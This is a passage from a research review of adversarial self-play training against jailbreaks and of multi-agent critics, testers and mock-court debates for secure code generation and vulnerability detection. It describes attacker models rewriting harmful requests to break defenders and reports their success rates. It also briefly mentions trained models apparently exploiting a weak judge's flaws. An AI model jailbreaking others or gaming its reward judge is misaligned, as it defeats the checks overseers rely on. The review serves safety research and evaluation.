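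| Instruction-following win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7% | 21.4% | −3.3 | −13% |

In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), Natasha Jaques, a co-author of the paper, reported up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs and only 5 per cent more refusals. These figures match the first and fifth rows of the table, but the first is a relative change and the second is in percentage points. Harmful outputs fell by six percentage points. Refusals of disguised harmless requests rose by about five points, from 1.6 to 6.4 per cent, which is a fourfold increase.

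The 95 per cent figure is also close to the best result on any test. Across nine tests of harmful requests, the average relative improvement was 45.2 per cent for this model and 33.4 to 44.7 per cent for the three Qwen models. Jaques's closing description of the method as "95% safer" is too strong.

The effect on instruction-following depends on the measure. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the Qwen models scored as well as before or slightly better. But on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions, such as those about length and format, all three Qwen models and the standard Llama model lost six to nine points.

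Attacks that adapt to the defender remained effective after training. One method that spreads a request over several turns succeeded on 76 per cent of harmful goals against the original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 66 per cent against the trained model. The success rate of a single-turn method that rewrites its prompt after each failure fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent.

### The gain over static training

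For the 14-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues report a further improvement of 17.33 per cent over a defender trained on static data, when both defenders also trained on the added conversational examples. This figure too is relative, and it matches the average change across 11 safety tests, two of which use harmless requests. More than half of it comes from one test, where attack success fell from 0.3 per cent to zero, which counts as a 100 per cent improvement. Without that test, the average is about 9 per cent.

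The same calculation for the other models gives much smaller gains.

| Model | Attack success on WildJailbreak, static training | Attack success on WildJailbreak, self-play | Average relative gain, 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | −1% |

Every model improved on WildJailbreak, but the training requests also came from it, so it is the test closest to the training data. Results also varied between checkpoints. For the Llama model without safety training, attack success on this test averaged 24.0 per cent over eight checkpoints, give or take about eight points, so a difference of four or five points could be chance.

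Self-play has a clearer advantage over static training without the conversational examples. In that setting, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 27.2 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model trained with self-play, compared with 51.4 per cent for static training. However, the self-play model's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Including the examples restored the score but reduced the safety gain.

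The static defender also appears to have trained only on the plain requests. If so, part of the difference may come from training on rewritten requests, even if the attacker doesn't keep learning.

Hidden reasoning greatly increased the share of harmless requests that Llama answered but hardly changed it for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without the conversational examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.2 per cent of disguised harmless requests if it reasoned first and 52.8 per cent if it didn't. Reasoning also raised its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 2.4 to 14.0 per cent. A version of the Qwen model with neither hidden reasoning nor the conversational examples resisted attacks slightly better than the version using the full method and had nearly the same AlpacaEval score.

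### Separate attackers and outside tests

Two later groups gave the attacker its own weights, arguing that opposite goals interfere when one model is trained on both. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train the two models together. Their attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one, so it gains nothing by making the defender produce gibberish. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, first train the attacker on examples of rewritten requests, then train one model while freezing the other.

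Both groups also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Liu and colleagues released, using different judges. The table shows how often attacks using disguised requests succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
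| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
| DAN, a set of jailbreaks | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

The gains hold up on three tests but disappear on the fourth. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version with the published code and found a much larger drawback than Liu and colleagues had. The share of disguised harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.8 to 72.8 per cent.

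The newer methods reduced attack success further. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Paulus and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender and 19.8 per cent of the time against Wen and colleagues'.

These studies also give better evidence on whether the attacker needs to keep learning. When Paulus and colleagues taught the attacker only the output format, attack success rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7 to 5.1 per cent on HarmBench. Wen and colleagues found a different benefit.

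| Training for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that has stopped learning | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

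Of the three trained defenders here, the co-trained one was the easiest to attack, but it refused far fewer harmless requests overall. An attacker that also disguises harmless requests may teach the defender to tell them from harmful ones. Wen and colleagues also found that when the defender reasoned before responding, the share of XSTest requests it answered fell to 70.0 per cent, so they let only the attacker reason.

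Markasserithodi and colleagues gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to find its own methods. Training reduced the average harm score of the defender's replies by 43.2 per cent in relative terms across five kinds of attack absent from training. The improvement was smaller against an attack that adapts to refusals, and translated attacks were slightly more effective after training on one of the two benchmarks. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

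### What the classifier counts as harm

The classifier or judge defines good behaviour in all these systems, and the definitions differ. In the reward table above, a safe answer that offers a would-be attacker related information scores lower than a refusal. Paulus and colleagues' judge does the opposite and gives plain refusals a low score. Wen and colleagues use the classifier Qwen3Guard and treat replies that it labels "controversial" as harmful. A defender can therefore earn the full reward in its own training and still behave in a way that another developer would call unsafe or unhelpful.

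When Liu and colleagues replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on 8 of 11 tests, by an average of 4.0 per cent in relative terms, but answered slightly fewer harmless requests. The average appears to leave out a test on which attack success fell to zero. Results of that kind account for most of the 17.33 per cent figure, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

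How the judge evaluates replies can matter more than whether the attacker learns. Paulus and colleagues normally have their judge pick the better of two replies. When the judge scored each reply separately, attack success rose from 4.7 to 14.1 per cent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent on WildJailbreak. A smaller judge gave higher scores during training, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the models were exploiting its weaknesses.

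Liu and colleagues argue that their gains are not an artefact of WildGuard, since other judges also found fewer successful attacks, and the outside tests support this. But safety judges make some of the same mistakes, and in MART human raters saw a smaller gain than the reward model did. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to train the defender and to score their main results. With GPT-4o as judge, the strongest automated attack they tried still succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent.

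### Larger models

The 2026 studies don't show whether these gains hold for large defenders. Liu, Wen and their colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the other two groups went no higher than 8 billion. MART used a 65-billion-parameter model, but it had little safety training to begin with.

*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies co-training to agents that plan and use tools, with Qwen3-8B as the defender. The final attacker succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time against the original defender and 49.8 per cent against the trained one. Training also raised the attacker's success rate against larger models, from 43.7 to 80.7 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B and from 12.3 to 22.5 per cent on GPT-5. The paper used these larger models only as targets, so it shows that the attacks carry over to them but does not test whether the defence does.

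Within the Qwen family, Self-RedTeam's average relative improvement grew with model size, from 33.4 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 44.7 per cent at 14 billion. Leading models start out much safer than any of these, so an attacker would have fewer successes to learn from. MART's training ended after four rounds for this reason. The classifier would also have to recognise harm in answers from a model far more capable than itself.

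## Experiments with security critics and testers in code generation

The training experiments used a classifier to decide what counted as harm. Code allows a stricter check, because a tester can run a program and attack it. The first systems to pair a code-writing agent with critics were not evaluated this way, and later studies that used such tests found one of them much less effective than first reported.

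### How researchers score generated code

**Static analysis** checks code for flaws without running it. Tools such as CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer compare the code with rules for known weaknesses, many of which are in the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *SPLASH* (2026) explains that these tools are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, such as a database query assembled from pieces of text. A missing check, however, often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) therefore treats a CodeQL score as a proxy for security, not a guarantee.

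Model judges are language models that read the code and list its flaws. They can detect a missing check, but they also report flaws that aren't there.

**Fuzz testing** runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. It is good at finding crashes, but it can miss security flaws that don't cause them, such as a bug that lets one user read another user's files.

Security tests, like those of Wu and colleagues, attack the program while it runs. CWEval is a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five programming languages, and the tests for each task check whether the code works and whether it has one particular kind of weakness. BaxBench has 392 tasks, each to write the server side of a web application, and attacks the resulting code with expert-written exploits.

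In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) compared three static tools and two model judges with their own reading of a sample of programs. Of the 42 programs in their results, 21 were vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, of 21 | Sound programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
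| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flaws, and Llama flagged every program it checked. Qwen once reported that a program leaked secrets through its log, although the program had no log. The sample is small and the judges are from 2024, but neither kind of checker could have ranked these programs reliably.

Security tests avoid most of these errors, but they find only the weaknesses that someone wrote a test for, and they can reject secure code. One CWEval task failed a program for hashing passwords with bcrypt, which is still considered secure, because the test accepted only two other methods.

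### Why function and security need a joint score

Many studies have measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. The two rates don't determine how much code is both working and secure. If a share f of programs work and a share s are secure, the share that are both can be anything from

max(0, f + s − 1) to min(f, s).

If 60 per cent of programs pass their functional tests and 60 per cent pass their security tests, the share that pass both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Wu and colleagues measure this share directly. Dai and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit, in which a secure program that passes a share p of its functional tests scores (eᵖ − 1) ÷ (e − 1), and an insecure one scores zero. A secure program that passes half its functional tests therefore scores 0.38.

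PromSec, a 2024 method, scans a program with Bandit, repairs it, and rewrites the request until Bandit reports no issues. Dai and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 on 1,140 Python tasks.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit finds no flaw | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes all functional tests, and three static tools find no flaw | 32.2% | 24.5% |

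PromSec made the code safer when judged by Bandit alone, but it left the user with fewer usable programs than before by the joint measure. To find out why, Dai and colleagues read 63 programs by another model, DeepSeek-Coder, that PromSec had turned from working but insecure to secure but broken. In 58 of them, PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code. When asked to create a set of files, a different method, CodeGuard+, once returned only an import statement and an empty function.

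*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) audited PromSec and two methods that train a model to write safer code, SVEN and SafeCoder. It used a benchmark whose tests check function and security together.

| Method | CodeQL finds no flaw | Passes the joint tests | Does not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
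| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static tools overstate security by 7 to 21 times. The ratios are correct, but they compare a test of security alone with a joint test of security and function, so some of the gap is broken code that CodeQL was never meant to catch. The audit's combined score requires a program to pass the joint tests and every other checker, so it can't be higher than the share passing the joint tests alone. The reported values, 7.0 to 15.5 per cent, are higher, so the figures in the table are safer to use.

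The audited methods ran on small or old models, which often fail at the task itself. Code from current agents usually works, as Wu and colleagues found, and its main fault is that it is insecure. A joint score is still necessary because a critic that keeps demanding more precautions can break code that a strong model got right.

### INDICT: two critics in conversation

*INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) pairs a code generator with two critics, one that reviews only safety and one that reviews only helpfulness. The same model plays all three roles.

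1. **Draft.** The writer produces a program.
2. **Safety critique.** The safety critic forms an opinion, then writes a search query, sometimes with a piece of the code attached. It can consult web search, Wikipedia or GPT-3.5, and reads what comes back.
3. **Helpfulness critique.** The helpfulness critic reads the safety critique and does the same for its own concern.
4. **Revision.** A summariser condenses the conversation, and the writer revises the program.
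5. **Execution.** The program runs. The critics read any errors or test results and comment again, and the writer makes another revision.

The cycle can repeat up to five times. Critics comment before the first run because insecure code could do damage, for example by deleting files.

Le and colleagues describe the arrangement between the critics as cooperative. They have different goals, but neither wins by defeating the other, and there is no judge.

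On two sets of 1,916 coding tasks from the benchmark CyberSecEval, INDICT raised the share of programs in which a detector found no flaw. With the model Command R, the share rose from 78.4 to 87.2 per cent on tasks that involved completing existing code, and from 68.2 to 81.0 per cent on tasks given as instructions. Le and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare INDICT with simpler methods on a fifth of the benchmark. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness by comparing each program with the one the model wrote unaided, so the unaided model scores 50.

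| Method | No flaw detected | More helpful than the unaided program |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Reflexion (one model reflects and retries), told to consider security | 86.9% | 69.6% |
| INDICT with a single critic for both concerns | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| INDICT with two critics | 90.9% | 81.4% |

The comparison between INDICT and Reflexion is better than most because the Reflexion baseline includes a reminder about security. That baseline achieved about two thirds of INDICT's gain in safety. Splitting the critic in two added 3.6 points for safety and 5 for helpfulness.

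An ablation with Command R, this time without outside knowledge, tests the critics and the stages separately. Its safety score also covers requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Critics | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Safety critic, before execution | 76.6% | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness critic, before execution | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Both, before execution | 78.1% | 59.8% |
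| Both, after execution | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Both, before and after | 81.8% | 68.9% |

Each critic mostly improved what it was asked about. Comments made before the code ran did more for safety, and comments made afterwards did more for helpfulness. Across four models, the critics alone raised safety by 9 to 23 points, and letting them search for outside knowledge added only 0.4 to 5 more. Small differences deserve little weight, since Command R without critics scored 63.0 per cent for safety in one ablation and 54.0 per cent in the ablation on outside knowledge.

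INDICT also made models less willing to help with harmful requests. On HarmBench prompts, including versions rewritten by five kinds of attack, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that a classifier called harmless, which includes refusals, rose from 68.4 to 82.4 per cent.

The code results depend on a weak detector. One benchmark in Le and colleagues' evaluation supplies a secure and a deliberately insecure solution to each task. The detector found no flaw in 88.8 per cent of the secure solutions and 72.6 per cent of the insecure ones. In PHP, it passed slightly more of the insecure solutions than the secure ones. INDICT raised the share of Llama-3-70B's solutions with no detected flaw from 85.2 to 94.8 per cent. This is higher than the share for the secure reference solutions, but it is hard to interpret because the detector passes most flawed code. The results also include no functional tests,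 only GPT-3.5's judgement of which program was more helpful.

### AutoSafeCoder: a coder, a reviewer and a fuzzer

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) added a step that runs the code on hostile inputs. A coding agent writes a Python function. A "static analyzer agent", which is a language model rather than a rule-based tool, then reads the code for weaknesses and suggests repairs, for up to four rounds. Next, a fuzzing agent writes some initial inputs, and a program alters them over 150 iterations, for instance by shuffling the characters of a string. If an input crashes the function, the coding agent receives the input and the error message.

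Nunez and colleagues compared AutoSafeCoder with GPT-4o alone on 121 tasks from the SecurityEval benchmark. Bandit flagged 59 of GPT-4o's programs (49 per cent) and 44 of AutoSafeCoder's (36 per cent). On HumanEval, a separate set of ordinary programming problems, GPT-4o alone solved 90.9 per cent and AutoSafeCoder 87.8 per cent. They describe this three-point drop in their abstract as no compromise in functionality. Because the two benchmarks share no tasks, the results don't show how often a program was both secure and correct.

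The paper has no ablation that removes one agent at a time, but it reports what each agent did. The reviewer approved 19 programs at once and another 63 after one to four revisions, and never approved the remaining 39. The fuzzer processed only 65 programs, partly because many had missing dependencies or needed special permissions. Sixty of the 65 didn't crash, and the coder repaired the other five. Even if all five crashes were security flaws, which is doubtful, the fuzzer can account for at most a third of the fall from 59 to 44, so most of the improvement must have come from one model reading another's code.

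INDICT and AutoSafeCoder are now mainly of historical interest. They established the critic and tester roles that later systems use, but their models are old, and neither paper shows how much of the code was both working and secure.

### Ten pipelines and a chain of debate

*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) compared ten ways to organise the work on two sets of tasks in C and Python. The main models were Mistral-7B, CodeLlama-7B, a Llama 3 model and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o used for some of the repairs. CodeQL made the final check in every case, and the table shows the share of programs in which it found no flaw.

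| Pipeline | SecLLMEval, 112 tasks | SecLLMHolmes, 106 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| One model looks for flaws and patches them | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| Models vote on whether code is flawed | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Models cross-check one another | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| Chain of debate | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects | 79.5% | 98.1% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects, models patch | 95.5% | 94.3% |
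| The same, with cross-checking | 97.3% | 99.1% |

In the chain of debate, models refine one another's arguments about the code without any outside tool. This method did much better than a single model on the first set and no better on the second. Cross-checking did slightly better on both, by two tasks on the first set and one on the second. CodeLlama-7B alone scored 88.7 per cent on SecLLMHolmes, well above every pipeline that relied only on discussion between models.

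The pipelines with CodeQL have far better results, but CodeQL both filters their programs and scores them, so a program that passes the filter will naturally pass the final check too. The choice of tasks adds to this advantage, because Sabir and colleagues built SecLLMEval from tasks on which CodeQL had found flaws in several models' code, and these are by definition flaws it can detect. The study did not test whether the programs worked, so it can't rule out that some passed the security check without working, as happened with PromSec.

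When Sabir and colleagues tried Bandit instead on the Python tasks, it passed all 74 programs while CodeQL still flagged one or two, so they concluded that Bandit is too permissive. Dai and colleagues found the reverse on their tasks, where CodeQL passed about 99 per cent of GPT-4o's programs and Bandit only 75 per cent. Neither tool is stricter in general, so a pipeline that filters with one and scores with the other would give a more believable result.

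The study does suggest why a tool might help. The single models were poor at finding flaws, with F1 scores of about 0.35 at best, but they correctly repaired about 70 per cent of the flaws that CodeQL identified. Models in a debate have to find a flaw themselves before they can fix it. However, a CodeQL check took 136 seconds on average, compared with under three seconds for a model call.

### MACGen: dividing the work

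Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, published in August, divide the work among four agents instead of having critics discuss a finished program.

1. **Plan.** A planner lists the steps needed to make the program work, and a code generator writes a draft from the plan.
2. **Security advice.** A security advisor reads the draft. If the draft is simple code that no attacker could reach, the advisor stops there. Otherwise it names likely weaknesses, retrieves relevant passages from published security standards, and turns them into a few instructions for this particular program. It drops any instruction that would stop the program doing its job.
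3. **Writing.** The code generator writes the program from the plan and the instructions.
4. **Review.** A reviewer checks function and security separately and sends back small corrections, up to twice.

Each agent receives only the final output of the earlier steps, such as the plan or the list of instructions, not the reasoning behind it. No agent runs the code, apart from a syntax check.

Yu and colleagues tested MACGen on CWEval with six models and included INDICT and RESCUE as baselines. RESCUE retrieves security guidance and examples for a single model. The security column leaves out programs that don't compile, and the joint columns count them as failures.

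| Method | Works, GPT-4o | Secure, GPT-4o | Both, GPT-4o | Both, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 80.7% | 53.9% | 50.4% | 41.9% |
| INDICT | 62.2% | 75.4% | 56.3% | 49.0% |
| RESCUE | 78.2% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 54.9% |
| MACGen | 79.8% | 79.3% | 70.6% | 61.5% |

INDICT raised GPT-4o's security score by 21.5 points but its joint score by only 5.9, because nearly a fifth of the programs stopped working. On security alone, INDICT would have scored about as high as RESCUE.

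MACGen had the highest joint score with every model tested. With GPT-4o, it led RESCUE by only four tasks out of 119, and RESCUE moved ahead when Yu and colleagues sampled three programs per task with more randomness. In that setting, 69.2 per cent of RESCUE's programs passed both tests, compared with 67.0 per cent of MACGen's. The extra agents helped weaker models more. With GPT-4o-mini, MACGen scored 66.4 per cent and RESCUE 51.3 per cent.

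The larger BaxBench tasks show the same methods with newer models. The figures are joint scores.

| Model | Direct request | Best retrieval method | INDICT | MACGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 16.6% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.7% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.4% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.2% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model here, a single model with retrieved guidance came within nine of MACGen's total on the 392 tasks. All the methods did far better than a direct request. But that request lacked the kind of security reminder that helped in Wu and colleagues' test, so the agents probably add less than the table suggests.

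The ablation with GPT-4o on CWEval supports the same conclusion. The security advisor alone raised the joint score from 50.4 to 66.4 per cent, four fifths of MACGen's total gain, but reduced the share of programs that worked by almost seven points. The reviewer alone raised the joint score to 62.2 per cent without reducing that share. The planner alone raised the joint score to 54.6 per cent and increased the share of programs that worked.

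### Critics that argue and agents that share the work

MACGen does better than INDICT on these tests, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work, because MACGen also has a collection of vetted security standards, while INDICT's critics search the web. Comparing MACGen with a variant called MACGen-Shared comes closer to isolating that effect. The variant has the same four agents, but the planner, advisor and generator pass on all their reasoning, and the reviewer makes both its checks in one continuous session.

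| Test and model | Shared reasoning | Finished products only |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, GPT-4o | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| CWEval, GPT-4o-mini | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 22.5% | 31.1% |
| BaxBench, GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 21.9% |

Sharing everything never helped, and in two of the four cases it made the results much worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to long prompts and to agents straying from their roles. In their example, a program looked up the full path of a file that didn't exist yet, so it lost the path it was supposed to write to. After reading the security critic's comments, the critic responsible for functionality began commenting on security too and missed the error.

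This is a particular problem for debate, since debaters have to read one another's arguments. Le and colleagues found something similar in INDICT. When the writer received the critics' whole conversation instead of a summary, helpfulness fell from 81.4 to 72.2 per cent and safety from 90.9 to 87.9 per cent.

Dividing the labour is also cheaper and faster. On 25 Python tasks with GPT-4o, INDICT used 1.4 million tokens and cost $4.68, MACGen used 221,000 tokens and cost $0.91, and RESCUE used 44,000 tokens and cost $0.23. INDICT averaged 213 seconds per task, MACGen 28 and RESCUE seven.

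None of these systems rewards or instructs an agent to oppose the writer as VulTrial's prosecutor opposes the defender. The chain of debate comes closest, but its study has no functional tests. It is therefore still unclear whether a truly adversarial critic would outperform a cooperative reviewer with the same information in code generation. The evidence so far favours giving critics separate jobs and short, specific messages.

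### Feedback from running the code

A reviewer that only reads code can reason its way to approving flawed code. A failed test is stronger evidence of a flaw, provided that the test is correct. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, October 2026) presents SecGent, in which a testing agent writes its tests before any code exists.

SecGent first searches the CWE catalogue for weaknesses that code written for the task might contain. The request may not mention the relevant weakness; for example, a request to write a log entry doesn't mention attacks on logs. A model therefore generates a hypothetical insecure solution, and the search uses that text as well as the request. The correct weakness was among the top five results for 89.1 per cent of CWEval tasks, compared with 47.1 per cent when the search used the request alone.

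The testing agent then writes one functional test and one security test, each of which may try several inputs. SecGent freezes both tests so that nobody can adjust them to suit the code. A coding agent writes the program from the request and the list of weaknesses without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the coding agent proposes a repair. SecGent keeps the repair only if it improves the result on one test without worsening the other. This rule should block PromSec's trick of deleting the vulnerable code, as long as the functional test covers what that code did.

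One task is to write a function that stores a user's values in the header of a web response. Prompted directly, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that stored any text, which would let an attacker add header lines. When the model was given retrieved CWE records, its code blocked the attack but accepted only a single language code, so it rejected the lists of languages that browsers normally send. SecGent's version rejected line breaks and accepted everything else. SecGent's code passed CWEval's own tests, which are hidden from SecGent, in four of five attempts.

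With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 92.1 per cent of SecGent's programs passed both kinds of CWEval test. Al Mamun and Uddin report that this was 4.8 per cent better than AutoGen, a framework in which agents converse, and 6.2 per cent better than the coding agent Claude Code with instructions to write secure code. The comparison with Claude Code is more informative because MACGen's baselines were not given such instructions, and it shows that a strong model with a good prompt already came close to SecGent's result.

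Running the tests accounts for a limited part of SecGent's success. Repairs based on test results improved the joint score by up to 6.7 per cent over the same system without feedback, mainly by fixing broken programs. Similarly, in INDICT's ablation, comments made after execution improved helpfulness more than safety. Most of the security gain seems to come from the knowledge supplied before the code is written, and execution then limits how much the extra precautions impair the code's function.

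Generated tests are also limited by the model that writes them. If the right weakness is missing from the five that SecGent retrieves, or the testing agent picks the wrong one to test, an insecure program can pass. CWEval suits this design because its tasks are short and each has one target weakness. SecGent's 92.1 per cent result therefore applies to small functions and is little evidence of how the method would do on a large program or on Wu and colleagues' tasks.

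## Benchmark tests of agents that argue over whether code is vulnerable

Agents that review existing code only have to say whether it is vulnerable, not improve it. Researchers can compare that verdict with a known answer, usually from a public record of a real flaw. The difficulty of the test depends on the safe code included with the vulnerable code. If the two look different, a model can do well by reacting to surface features, such as memory-copying operations.

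### Testing a function and its repaired version

Paired evaluation mostly removes this shortcut. The detector reviews a vulnerable function and, separately, the developers' repaired version. Each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Flagged | Passed |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both passed | Passed | Passed |
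| Reversed | Passed | Flagged |

Most of the results in this section come from PrimeVul, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues built from real C and C++ projects. Its test set has 435 pairs, each containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two functions share at least 80 per cent of their text, and sometimes the repair adds only a single check. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the best model, GPT-4, classified both functions correctly in about one pair in eight.

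The share of pairs with both right is stricter than recall, but guessing can produce it too. Suppose a detector ignores the code and flags each function independently with probability p. Then

both right = p(1 − p), and reversed = (1 − p)p.

A detector that guesses "vulnerable" at random with probability p labels both functions in a pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), and labels both wrongly just as often. That probability is highest when p is one half, at 25 per cent. A detector that guesses "vulnerable" 80 per cent of the time gets both labels right in 16 per cent of pairs, gets both wrong in 16 per cent, flags both functions as vulnerable in 64 per cent and flags neither in 4 per cent.

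Subtracting the reversed pairs from the right ones therefore leaves only real discrimination. The result has a simple meaning. Recall on the vulnerable functions is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both flagged. The false positive rate on the repaired functions is the share with both flagged plus the share reversed. The "both flagged" pairs cancel, which gives

both right − reversed = recall − false positive rate.

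Accuracy over all the functions is 50 per cent plus half this difference. A detector that flags 60 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 55 per cent of the repaired ones has a difference of five points, so its accuracy is 52.5 per cent.

Many detectors get fewer pairs right than random guessing would, because they tend to give two nearly identical functions the same label. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of pairs right and reverses another 25 per cent, so a detector that gets 10 per cent right and reverses only 2 per cent is still better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

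### From an auditor and a critic to a mock court

GPTLens, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was made for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Widyasari and colleagues adapted it to ordinary code by changing "smart contract" to "code" in its instructions. Two auditors each list up to three possible flaws. A critic then rates every flaw for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker, and the ratings form a score out of 9:

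score = 0.5 × correctness + 0.25 × severity + 0.25 × profitability.

A proposed flaw counts as a vulnerability if the critic scores it 5 or higher. The critic has instructions to be harsh, but with GPT-4o its median score was 6.75, so it accepted most of the flaws the auditors proposed. The auditors proposed nearly six flaws per function, whether or not the function had any.

In VulTrial, the mock court, a jury gives the verdict instead of the critic. Widyasari and colleagues call the prosecutor the security researcher, the defender the code author and the jury the review board. The security researcher speaks first, followed by the code author, the moderator and the review board, which can rule an allegation valid, partially valid or invalid.

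In one published VulTrial case, the researcher agent alleged that a function didn't check for negative array indexes, which would let an attacker read other memory, and that it handled data types unsafely. The code author agent conceded the first point and disputed the second. The review board found the first valid and severe and the second only partially valid. It correctly flagged the function as vulnerable. The benchmark scores only this label, so VulTrial would have received the same score if it had flagged the function because of the data types instead.

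The table shows the four outcomes on PrimeVul with GPT-4o in every role. The single agent reasons step by step before it answers.

| Method | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Both right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9.20% | 9.89% | 74.26% | 6.67% | 2.53 points |
| GPTLens | 10.11% | 55.40% | 28.05% | 6.44% | 3.67 points |
| VulTrial | 18.62% | 41.15% | 28.74% | 11.49% | 7.13 points |
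| VulTrial, tuned moderator | 22.07% | 35.40% | 30.80% | 11.72% | 10.35 points |

Widyasari and colleagues report a headline improvement of 102 per cent for VulTrial over the single agent. This is correct for the first column, where the share roughly doubles, but VulTrial also reversed many more pairs, which cancels about half of the gain. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones puts the single agent ahead of guessing by 11 pairs out of 435 and VulTrial by 31. Accuracy over all 870 functions rises from 51.3 to 53.6 per cent.

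Some of the doubling comes from flagging more code. The single agent flagged about 18 per cent of functions, and VulTrial flagged about 56 per cent. Even if functions were flagged at random, that increase would raise the share of pairs judged correctly from 15 to 25 per cent.

With 435 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way on VulTrial's difference and about four on the single agent's. VulTrial is therefore probably better than guessing, but the single agent may not be. The 4.6-point gap between them could be due to chance. Widyasari and colleagues ran VulTrial three times and found a standard deviation of 0.7, but that measures variation between runs on the same pairs, which adds less uncertainty than the choice of pairs.

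The GPT-3.5 results show that the first column can be misleading. VulTrial got 15.63 per cent of pairs right, 152 per cent more than one agent, but reversed 14.25 per cent, a difference of only 1.38 points, or six pairs. Widyasari and colleagues suggest this version as a cheap alternative because it cost $7.46 for the whole test and got more pairs right than GPT-4o alone, which cost $8.10. Measured by the difference between pairs right and pairs reversed, GPT-4o alone was the better detector, although both were close to guessing. VulTrial with GPT-4o cost about $32.

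### Which roles helped, and what more rounds did

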